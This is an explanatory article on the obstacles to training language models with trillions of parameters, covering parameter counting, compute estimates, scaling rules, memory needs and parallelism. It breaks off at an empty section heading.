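# Obstacles to training AI models with trillions of parameters

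## How the size of the largest models is counted

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next piece, and a chatbot or coding assistant produces its answers by choosing one piece after another. This behavior comes mostly from a huge collection of learned numbers, called parameters, rather than from code written by hand. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was very large for its time, had 175 billion in 2020. As of December 2026, Chinese companies have released models with more than two trillion, and Elon Musk has announced models of six and ten trillion at his company xAI.

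Memory, networking, chips, electricity, law and numerical stability all limit the building of models with trillions of parameters. How tight those limits are for a given model depends on what its parameter count measures, and the headline figure leaves out a good deal.

### Tokens, pretraining and loss

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, using a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model has 248,320 entries, according to the Qwen team's model card. Training starts with pretraining, the long phase in which the model learns to predict tokens in a very large body of data. Alibaba Cloud reported that it pretrained an earlier model, Qwen3-Max, on 36 trillion tokens.

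The loss measures how far off the predictions are. At each position it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Developers track the average over many positions. A model that gave every entry in Qwen's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 248,320, or about 12.4. If it gave the right token a probability of one half each time, the loss would be 0.69. After each batch of text, an optimization algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss.

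After pretraining comes post-training, in which the developer trains the model on worked examples and rewards it for success at tasks. This normally changes the values of the parameters but not their number. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, 99 days after Kimi K3, it did no new pretraining and kept the same 2.8 trillion parameters, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

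### Total and active parameters

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. GPT-3 was dense, so enlarging it would have increased the computation per token in the same proportion. The recent trillion-parameter models whose designs are public mostly use a mixture of experts (MoE) instead. Many of their layers contain a large number of small sub-networks called experts. A component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. Developers can therefore add parameters by adding experts, with little change in the computation per token.

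An MoE model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the learned numbers it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters for the model, which uses 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token. K3 has sixteen times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but needs less arithmetic per token.

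An early misjudgment of K3 is a good way to see how the two figures relate. When Kimi (2026) announced the model on July 16, the launch page gave the total and the ratio of 16 to 896 but no active count. An article on DeepLearning.AI's site, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, estimated 50 billion, which is exactly what 2.8 trillion × 16/896 comes to. The technical report then gave about twice that. The multiplication misses the parts that every token passes through whatever the router does, such as the attention layers (which relate tokens to one another) and a shared expert. More precise figures of 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion, which genaiassembling took from the report in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, allow a rough split. Write *S* for the parameters in constant use and *R* for those in the routed experts, and suppose that the experts are all the same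 size:

*S* + *R* = 2,780 billion

*S* + (16/896) × *R* = 104.2 billion

The solution is *R* ≈ 2,724 billion and *S* ≈ 56 billion. Routed experts hold about 98% of the model's parameters but account for less than half of the parameters used to process any one token.

The total parameter count determines how much memory a model fills, while the active count, the number of parameters used for each token, roughly determines how much arithmetic each token requires. A company can increase one without the other, so "twice as large" may mean twice the storage with the same arithmetic per token, or something else.

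The total and active parameter counts both depend slightly on counting conventions. A model needs a table that turns each vocabulary entry into a list of numbers (the embedding) and usually a second matrix of the same shape that turns its output back into token scores. Some developers leave these out of their counts. In the largest Qwen 3.8 model, each list has 8,192 numbers, so one table holds about 2 billion parameters. Two would hold about 4 billion, which is under 0.2% of the total but more than 4% of the active count. The choice makes a much larger difference for small models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, puts its smallest model at 1.08 billion parameters with these matrices and 0.88 billion without, while its largest goes from 379 to 376 billion. *KITE* (2026), a paper on expanding existing models, leaves the matrices out of the active count but includes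 the routers and shared experts, and cautions that the result is not a measurement of the resources needed to run the model.

Rounding can matter more than any of this. Kimi calls K3 a "3T-class" model, but it has 2.78 trillion parameters. The difference of 220 billion is larger than all of GPT-3.

### From parameters to training compute

Developers and forecasters often compare training runs by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run (floating-point operations, or FLOP). A standard approximation is

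*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each active parameter by some input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter per token. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. This costs about twice as much, because every layer needs one calculation for its own parameters and another to pass the error signal to the layer before it. Two operations forwards and four backwards make six.

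DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a convenient case because its developer published all the ingredients. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, reported 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active ones and 33 trillion training tokens. Hence

*C* ≈ 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using V4-Pro's total parameter count in the formula instead of its active count would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, about 33 times too much. For GPT-3, a dense model that OpenAI trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same formula gives 3.2 × 10²³. V4-Pro therefore took roughly thirty times the compute of GPT-3 with fewer than a third as many active parameters, mostly because it was trained on more data.

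A model's total parameter count can be a very poor guide to the compute used to train it. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion total parameters, 13 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2 is about 3.5 times the size of V4-Flash but took only about 1.2 times as much compute to train.

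The formula is an approximation. It leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with each other, which in standard attention quadruples when the text doubles in length. It also covers only pretraining, and it counts only useful arithmetic, so it excludes any work repeated after a failure.

### How large models have become

The most reliable published sizes come from a developer's own technical report or model card, particularly when the developer has also released the weights, because anyone can then download the files and count the parameters. The figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are of this kind. So are those for Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters according to both its model card and Alibaba's announcement.

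An executive's remark is weaker evidence, since it may describe a plan. What is known about the size of xAI's Grok models comes largely from Musk. In July 2026 he said the next model, Grok 4.6, would have 2 trillion parameters, compared with 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5, as the Chinese portal 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). But the Grok 4.6 released in August still had 1.5 trillion, according to iPhone in Canada's *xAI Launches Grok 4.6 to Take On GPT-5* (2026). In September Musk gave a figure of 2.5 trillion for Grok 4.8, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). His figures for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are indirect. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, he describes the 6 trillion parameters of Grok 5 as double the size of those two models, which implies about 3 trillion for each.

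Outsiders infer other figures from leaks, prices or speed. The table includes one of them, for GPT-4, because writers often repeat it.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Where the total comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion (dense) | Developer's report |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | – | Outsiders |
| Grok 3, Grok 4 | 2025 | about 3 trillion | – | Implied by Musk |
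| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Developer's report |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Developer's report |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 | 2026 | 1.5 trillion | – | Musk, press reports |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Developer's report |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Developer's model card |
| Grok model in training, July | 2026 | 2 trillion | – | Musk |
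| Grok 4.8 (in testing) | 2026 | 2.5 trillion | – | Musk |

The largest models have grown unevenly. If Musk's figures are right, xAI's models went from about 3 trillion parameters down to 1.5 trillion, then part of the way back up. Among Chinese developers, model size jumped recently and suddenly with K3. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, the largest Chinese models before K3 were V4-Pro and the delivery company Meituan's LongCat-2.0, both with 1.6 trillion parameters.

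### Models whose size is secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. Kimi itself ranks K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody outside the three companies can say with confidence whether the strongest models are also the largest.

Some estimates come from leaks. scaling01's 2026 comparison, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes K3 as the first open-weight model larger than "the original 1.8T parameter GPT-4", but does not mention that OpenAI never confirmed that number. The news site Semafor had reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters. Which open model was the first to exceed GPT-4 in size depends on which figure is used.

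Price is an unreliable measure of a model's size. Larger models cost more to run, but prices also depend on margins, discounts and the efficiency of the serving software. Kimi charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3 at launch. K3.1 Pro is the same size, but 虎嗅网 lists its prices as $2 and $10, a third lower.

A model's output speed limits how many active parameters it can have, because the chips must fetch those parameters from memory to produce each token. K3 produced 62 tokens per second at launch, according to the DeepLearning.AI article, and Kimi stores its weights in a format of about 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At 104 billion active parameters, that means fetching 52 gigabytes per token, or about 3.2 terabytes per second for a single stream of text. An outsider estimating the active count from the output speed would have to guess both the memory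 speed and the format. Someone who got the memory speed right but assumed 8 bits per parameter would arrive at 52 billion, half the true number. Providers also process many users' requests together and spread a model over many chips, which makes the estimate less reliable still. The method also can't reveal the total parameter count, even if the active count is exact.

A more careful method uses factual recall. A model can work out many answers by reasoning, but it has to store obscure facts, so its knowledge of them should increase with its total size. DeepSeek's results fit this idea. The smaller V4-Flash lagged V4-Pro on tests of knowledge but came close on reasoning when it was allowed to think for longer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameter count from its answers to factual questions in seven tiers. Its estimates for four Kimi models, each with a true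 total of 1 trillion parameters, were 682 billion, 909 billion, 1.1 trillion and 1.4 trillion.

So the method finds the right order of magnitude but can miss by 30 or 40% in either direction. It is also very sensitive to small differences in accuracy. The lowest and highest of those predictions came from accuracy scores of 69.2% and 74.2%, so five percentage points were enough to double the estimated size. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% in its ordinary mode and 57.4% with extended reasoning. If the same relation held at that level, the method would give two size estimates for the same model, one about 2.5 times the other.

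Rumored counts are even less reliable. In August 2026, 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* repeated a claim that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters and an estimate of 8 trillion for Mythos 5. The same paragraph attributes Mythos, an Anthropic model, to OpenAI, and lists Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion, although Alibaba's own figure is 2.4 trillion. These numbers may turn out to be right, but they can't be used as evidence of what companies have managed to train.

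### The largest scale in December 2026

The largest models whose developers have disclosed their size are Kimi K3 and its successor, listed on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, each with 2.8 trillion total parameters. By Musk's account, Grok 3 and Grok 4 are slightly larger, at about 3 trillion. Closed models may well exceed both figures.

Announced models are much larger. Musk said in April 2026 that xAI was training seven models at once at its Colossus II data center, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Grok 5 had not been released by early December. 虎嗅网 reports that Moonshot plans to make its next flagship model larger than K3, but gives no figure.

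The 10 trillion figure counts all of the model's parameters, but the compute needed to train it depends on how many are active per token, which Musk has not given. V4-Pro, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max all activate between 3 and 4% of their parameters. At that ratio, a 10-trillion-parameter model would use 300 to 400 billion parameters per token. Training it on as many tokens as V4-Pro would take 6 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six to eight times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

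## What it means to have trained a model of a given size

Musk's ten-trillion-parameter model would not be the first of that size on record. Alibaba researchers reported pretraining one in 2021, and a Chinese supercomputing project followed in 2022 with a figure of 174 trillion. Whether these are precedents depends on what "trained" means. It can stand for at least four claims:

1. The model fits in memory: the machines can hold its parameters and the extra numbers that training needs.
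2. The model runs training steps: the machines can process a batch of text and update the parameters, at some measured speed.
3. The model has had enough data to make good predictions.
4. The model is worth its cost: a smaller or cheaper one would not have done as well.

Which obstacles matter depends on what counts as having trained a model. A shortage of memory stops the model from fitting, and slow connections between chips can make each training step take too long to be useful. Scarce chips and electricity, export controls, loss spikes and failing hardware rarely prevent a short test, but they can keep a run from processing enough data. Even a completed run may produce a model that nobody wants to pay for.

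### Ten trillion parameters in ten days

The Alibaba model was an MoE with 48 layers and 10,240 experts in each. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes pretraining it for about ten days on at most 512 Nvidia V100 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual chips for training AI).

Fitting the ten-trillion-parameter model in memory was hard. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) count 20 bytes of memory per parameter for a standard setup: 6 for copies of the parameter itself, 6 for the correction computed from each batch, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. At that rate, ten trillion parameters would need 200 terabytes. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes, so 512 of them hold about 16 terabytes, less than the 20 terabytes needed for a single 2-byte copy of the model. Lin and colleagues moved part of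 the model into the servers' ordinary memory, which added about 48 terabytes. The total of about 64 terabytes is still far below 200, so they must have kept much less per parameter than the standard setup does.

The model then fit, but each step took about 180 seconds, mostly because of the time spent moving data between the two kinds of memory. To save time, the team first trained a version in which all 48 layers shared one set of weights, so it had only about 210 billion distinct parameters. This version ran on 256 GPUs at 14 seconds per step. The team then copied the shared weights into all 48 layers and trained the layers separately.

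The paper gives a total of 15,000 steps without saying how many came after the copying, but the step times allow an estimate. Ten days are 864,000 seconds, so if *x* is the number of full-size steps,

14 × (15,000 − *x*) + 180 × *x* ≈ 864,000

and *x* is about 3,900. The model spent roughly eight days at its full size.

The paper also does not give a token count for this run. Each GPU processed 8 sequences per step. If these were 512 tokens long, as in the paper's smaller experiments, 15,000 steps on 512 GPUs would come to about 30 billion tokens, or 3 tokens for every thousand parameters. The real figure would be lower because the first stage used half as many GPUs.

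Lin and colleagues showed that the larger model's loss fell faster per training example than that of their earlier one-trillion-parameter model, but they left open whether it would do better at actual tasks. One of their small experiments suggests that a larger model may not do better without enough training. They measured perplexity, a form of the loss in which lower is better, on a set of Wikipedia articles. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained by the same two-stage method on a limited budget scored 23.6, much worse than a 350-million-parameter model at 16.6. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 16.5 only after longer training.

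### Speed tests

Another well-known "trillion-parameter model" ran on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) studied how to split such a model across AMD chips efficiently. They ran a dense one-trillion-parameter model for ten steps, reached 32% of the chips' peak speed, and then tested how well the setup scaled to 3,072 GPUs. They stated that they did not aim to train the models to completion.

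The trillion-parameter run on Frontier did not produce a trained model, although headlines said it had. *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, a blog post prompted by those headlines, pointed this out and estimated that 3,072 GPUs would need between 107 days and 9.8 years for a full run on 1 to 30 trillion tokens. This estimate is too low because it assumes peak speed. At the speed Dash and colleagues measured, the range is about 1 to 30 years. The ten steps they ran covered about 33 million tokens, assuming sequences of 2,048 tokens, and would have taken under two hours.

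A speed test can also use settings that a real training run could not. The scaling test on 3,072 GPUs used batches of 9,600 sequences, or nearly 20 million tokens at the same sequence length. Dash and colleagues knew of no open model trained with batches above 16 million tokens, and they said a major challenge was that the loss can diverge when batches are large.

The figure of 174 trillion parameters comes from *BaGuaLu* (2022), a project that aimed to train "brain scale" models on the whole of China's New Generation Sunway Supercomputer, using more than 37 million processor cores. Its abstract reports a speed of over 10¹⁸ operations per second for a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, but only the "capability" to train one with 174 trillion. The abstract mentions no token count, training time or finished model. Yet a Tom's Hardware article, *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS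 Supercomputer*, reported that Chinese scientists had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, and a survey, *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), listed that model in a table of released models along with Google's BERT.

At the speed reached in the newest test of this kind, a full training run would take much less time. In *BaGuaLu-2*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an MoE model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs at just over 2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. Pretraining Kimi K2, which is the same size, required about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about 17 days at that speed.

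The same paper shows that an MoE model can fit in memory on one step and not on the next, because the router sometimes sends far more tokens than usual to the experts on one GPU. In a test with a 423-billion-parameter model, this happened in about 2.9% of steps, with loads up to 2.6 times the even share. With memory settings chosen for ordinary steps, these spikes caused crashes, and each restart took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. Safer settings prevented the crashes but cut the share of the GPUs' peak speed that went to useful computation from 30.0% to 24.6%. If the spikes come at random, a ten-step test would miss them about three times in four.

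### A finished run

Microsoft and Nvidia jointly developed Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues trained it on 270 billion tokens with A100 GPUs in Nvidia's Selene supercomputer. They don't give a total duration, but they report that each step took 60.1 seconds on 2,240 GPUs and 44.4 seconds on 3,360. At 3.9 million tokens per step, the run needed about 69,000 steps, which would have taken five to seven weeks without interruptions. The learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the updates are, covered 340 billion tokens, so training stopped about a fifth short of the schedule's end, although Smith and colleagues describe 270 billion as the target.

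| Model | Total parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6-10T (2021) | 10 trillion, MoE | under 30 billion (estimate) | 256, then 512 V100 GPUs | about 10 days |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion, dense | 270 billion | 2,240 to 3,360 A100 GPUs | 5 to 7 weeks (estimate) |
| BaGuaLu (2022) | 174 trillion ("capability") | – | Sunway, over 37 million cores | – |
| Frontier test (2023) | 1 trillion, dense | about 33 million (estimate) | up to 3,072 AMD GPUs | ten steps |

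Megatron-Turing NLG has the fewest parameters in the table and is the only one of the four with a strong case for having had enough data. It beat GPT-3 on most of the tests the two shared and set records on some. These results didn't settle whether it was worth its cost, but that became clear within months.

### How much data is enough

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more data. They trained over 400 dense models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and one of their three methods fitted the results with the formula

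*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data.

Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% less data. At the best split, the gain from the extra parameters exactly cancels the harm from the missing data:

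α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

The fitted exponents are nearly equal. If α = β, the equation reduces to *D*/*N* = (*B*/*A*)^(1/α), so the ratio is the same for every compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with α near 0.35, *B* must be about 2.85 times *A* to give the familiar 20 tokens per parameter.

To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about two thirds of the compute used to train Megatron-Turing NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters but was trained on only half a token per parameter. Chinchilla scored higher on four of the five tests on which the paper directly compares them. Some margins were small (80.8% against 80.2% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense), but Chinchilla also needed far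 less compute to run. Megatron-Turing NLG was a good model by the standards of early 2022, but its training used compute inefficiently.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least training compute, but a model can keep learning past that point. A company that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model for much longer, because each answer then costs less. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

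Applying the rule to models with trillions of parameters also means extrapolating far beyond the experiments behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 21.2 trillion training tokens for a one-trillion-parameter model and 216 trillion for a ten-trillion-parameter model, but their experiments stopped at 16 billion parameters. They had only two comparable large runs to check the rule against, and they saw signs that the best models at high compute might be even smaller than it predicts.

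### Why the rule does not carry over to sparse models

In the derivation for dense models, the same *N* determines both the loss and the compute. In an MoE model, the active parameters determine the compute, but the loss also depends on the total, so adding experts lowers the loss with almost no extra compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites a model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters that matched a dense model of 6.1 billion, using less than a seventh of the compute. Neither 17.5 billion nor 0.85 billion would be the right number to multiply by 20 to estimate how many training tokens that model needs.

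The same paper finds that at fixed compute, the best number of tokens per active parameter rises as experts are added. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) fits a formula to MoE models with up to 79 billion total parameters. At a fixed amount of useful arithmetic, the predicted loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the edge of the tested range, where 98.5% of the parameters are inactive for any one token. With the hardware and time fixed instead, at four servers for five days, a less sparse design did better because the sparsest models used the chips so inefficiently that they processed too little data. The right amount of data for a sparse model therefore depends partly on the cluster.

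Developers' actual choices vary widely:

| Model | Training tokens | Per active parameter | Per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 270 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 |

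V4-Pro's ratio of 21 training tokens per total parameter probably fits the Chinchilla rule only by coincidence. *DeepSeek-V4* reports almost the same number of tokens for V4-Flash, which is less than a fifth of the size, so DeepSeek seems to have chosen the amount of data without regard to the ratio.

A dense model with ten trillion parameters would take a projected 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, roughly 200 times the earlier estimate of 6 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a sparse model of the same size. The rule behind the dense projection therefore can't be used to show that a sparse model of that size is out of reach.

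### Did Alibaba settle the question in 2021?

The early reports invite the opposite mistake too. The argument goes like this:

1. Alibaba trained a ten-trillion-parameter model in 2021.
2. If someone has trained a model of a given size, the obstacles at that size are solvable.
3. Chips have become faster and more plentiful since then.
4. So size is no obstacle to a ten-trillion-parameter model today.

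The argument works only if "trained" changes meaning between its premises. Premise 1 is true if the word means that the model fit in memory and ran a few thousand steps. Premise 2 is plausible only if it means more than that, since a ten-day run provides little evidence about problems that build up over months, such as hardware failures, or about whether the resulting model would be any good.

Premise 3 is true, but the task has also grown. Even at their theoretical peak of 125 trillion operations per second, 512 V100s could perform only about 5.5 × 10²² operations in ten days. The sparse ten-trillion-parameter run described above needs over a thousand times as many. Whether a company can get that much computing power and keep it running long enough depends on chip supply, electricity and reliability, none of which M6-10T tested at the necessary scale.

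The run showed that 512 GPUs of a 2017 design are enough to store and update ten trillion parameters, at three minutes per step.

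## Fitting a model across many chips and moving its data

One rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 GPUs has more fast memory than the 512 GPUs on which Alibaba ran M6-10T. Properly training a ten-trillion-parameter model still requires several racks just to fit it in memory, because 16-bit weights are only about an eighth of the data that must stay in memory during training. Thousands of chips also have to exchange data at every step, and they sit idle whenever the data arrives late.

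### What training keeps in memory

An AI chip keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor in the same package. During training, HBM has to hold the weights (the model's parameters) and the gradients, which are the corrections computed from the current batch. It also holds the optimizer state, a running record used to set the size of each update, and the activations, which are intermediate results needed for the backward pass.

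The usual figure for the first three is 16 bytes per parameter. It assumes the Adam optimizer and mixed precision, in which most arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for the 16-bit gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for a running average of the gradient
- 4 bytes for a running average of its square

Training needs the 32-bit copy because most updates are tiny. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is 1 + 1/128, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again. A thousand such updates would leave the weight at 1 in BF16 but raise it to about 2 in the 32-bit copy. The 20 bytes that Smith and colleagues counted for Megatron-Turing NLG include another 4 for a 32-bit gradient.

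Muon, a newer optimizer, needs less memory than Adam. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another recent model, explains that Muon keeps a single running average per parameter, so the total falls to 12 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4-Pro. Muon is harder to split across GPUs because it needs the whole gradient matrix at once, whereas Adam updates each number separately, so engineers can divide its state anywhere. *DeepSeek-V4* describes assigning whole matrices to GPUs and padding the uneven remainder, which typically took less than 10% extra memory. MoE models suit Muon well because their experts are many small, separate matrices. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on a related optimizer, gives this as one reason Moonshot could use Muon for a trillion parameters.

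Storing the working weights in 8 bits removes only one of the 16 bytes used per parameter, because the 32-bit copy remains. Storing Adam's two averages in 8 bits instead of 32 would remove six.

| Setup | Bytes per parameter | Ten trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with 32-bit gradients | 20 | 200 terabytes |
| Adam, standard | 16 | 160 terabytes |
| Muon | 12 | 120 terabytes |
| Muon, 8-bit working weights | 11 | 110 terabytes |
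| Adam, 8-bit averages | 10 | 100 terabytes |

These totals are for one copy of the model. Labs usually train several copies in parallel on different data, and ten full copies at 16 bytes per parameter would take 1,600 terabytes. Sharding reduces this duplication. Dividing one set of optimizer state (including the 32-bit weights) among the ten copies cuts the total to 520 terabytes, and dividing the weights and gradients too cuts it to 160 terabytes.

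The memory needed for activations depends on how much text is being processed at once, not only on the number of parameters. V4-Pro has 61 layers and represents each token as 7,168 numbers. Storing just one such list per layer, at 16 bits per number, takes about 0.87 megabytes per token, or some 82 terabytes for a full batch of 94.4 million tokens. That is several times the size of the model's training state. Developers avoid this by processing the batch in small pieces (microbatches) and by discarding some activations and recomputing them later. For Kimi K2, Moonshot recomputed steps that took little compute to repeat but whose results took a lot of memory to store, according to InfoQ (2025).

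### Ten trillion parameters in racks

A GB200 GPU has about 192 gigabytes of HBM and a GB300 has 288, so a rack of 72 GPUs holds roughly 13.8 or 20.7 terabytes, slightly less in practice. Twelve GB200 racks or eight GB300 racks can hold the 160 terabytes of standard training state, and a few more racks leave room for activations. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has nearly 1,400 such racks. Memory capacity alone does not prevent a company with a cluster that size from training the model, although buying that much HBM is a separate problem.

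InfoQ reports that Moonshot could train Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model, on any multiple of 32 servers with eight H800 GPUs each. The smallest such cluster has 256 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about 20 terabytes. A trillion parameters at 12 bytes each need 12 terabytes, which leaves about 8 terabytes for activations.

### Dividing the work

Data parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a complete copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The copies combine their gradients once per step, and much of this exchange can overlap with the backward pass. But adding GPUs does not reduce the size of each copy. The batch may also contain too few sequences to give each copy one. V4-Pro's largest batch contains about 23,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens, but only 90 sequences of a million tokens, the length DeepSeek reached late in training. When there are more GPUs than sequences,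 several GPUs must work on the same sequence and exchange data in the attention layers.

Fully sharded data parallelism solves the memory problem by storing only a slice of every weight matrix on each GPU. The GPUs collect the full matrix just before they use it and then discard it, in both the forward and the backward pass. Afterwards, they send each slice's gradients to the GPU that stores it. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan et al., 2026) calculates that this moves 1.5 times as much data as ordinary data parallelism for one microbatch. With eight microbatches the ratio is 12, because sharded parallelism repeats these transfers for every microbatch while ordinary data parallelism synchronizes only once per step. GPUs can reduce the delay by requesting the next weights while they are still computing with the current ones.

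Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across GPUs and keeps them split during computation. Each GPU computes part of the layer's output, and the group then combines the parts. This communication happens in every layer for every microbatch, and it is hard to overlap with computation because the parts are not ready until the multiplication finishes. Tensor parallelism works well only over very fast links such as NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs in a server or rack. Larger groups also leave each GPU with smaller multiplications, which use the chip less efficiently.

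Fan and colleagues derive the best group size for a simplified case that combines tensor parallelism with sharded weights and ignores overlap:

*t* = √(1.2 × (*h*′/*s*) × (*B*ₜ/*B*_c))

Here *h*′ is the width of the layer's middle part, *s* the number of tokens per GPU, *B*ₜ the bandwidth within the tensor-parallel group and *B*_c the bandwidth used for collecting weights. If *h*′ is 28,672 and *B*ₜ is nine times *B*_c, the best group has about six GPUs with 8,192 tokens per GPU and about two with 65,536. So when each GPU processes many tokens, moving weights takes less time than moving activations.

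Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different GPUs. Each stage passes its output to the next, which requires little communication and works over slower networks. However, the last stage sits idle until the first microbatch arrives, and the first stage sits idle after finishing early. With *p* equal stages and *m* microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each GPU idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. With 16 stages, that is 48% for 16 microbatches and 10% for 128. There can be no more stages than layers, and a stage with more work than the others delays them all.

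Expert parallelism places whole experts on different GPUs. In every MoE layer, GPUs send each token to the ones that hold its chosen experts (the dispatch) and then return the results (the combine). A token never goes to more GPUs than it has active experts, so the traffic per GPU stops growing as the group gets larger. Expert-parallel groups can therefore be much bigger than tensor-parallel ones.

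The main weakness is uneven load, because the other GPUs have to wait for the one with the most popular experts. To even out the load for K3, Moonshot copied busy experts to spare slots on other GPUs. According to *InfiX-V1* (2026), which builds on that work, having as many spare slots as regular ones is enough to balance the computation exactly. For K3's 896 experts on 64 GPUs, that means 14 regular experts and 14 spare slots on each GPU. Traffic between GPUs can still be uneven, because the amount of data sent depends on where the copies are.

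Large runs combine several of these methods. *Dion3* describes Moonshot as using mainly pipeline and expert parallelism for K2. Fan and colleagues at Nvidia combined sharded weights with other methods and collected the weights separately for each matrix multiplication. On a stand-in for V4-Pro, their system was 27 to 31% faster than a tuned setup with pipeline stages. It also ran an internal two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GB300 GPUs at 1.3 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. Per-GPU speed fell by only 2% when the number of GPUs rose from 4,096 to 12,288 and the amount of work grew in proportion.

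That was a speed test by the hardware's manufacturer, but it is strong evidence that networking does not prevent pretraining at this scale. At the same speed, a sparse ten-trillion-parameter model needing 6 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 53 to 71 days to train. Whether it could reach that speed depends largely on how much data it must send between chips to reach its experts.

### Hiding the traffic between experts

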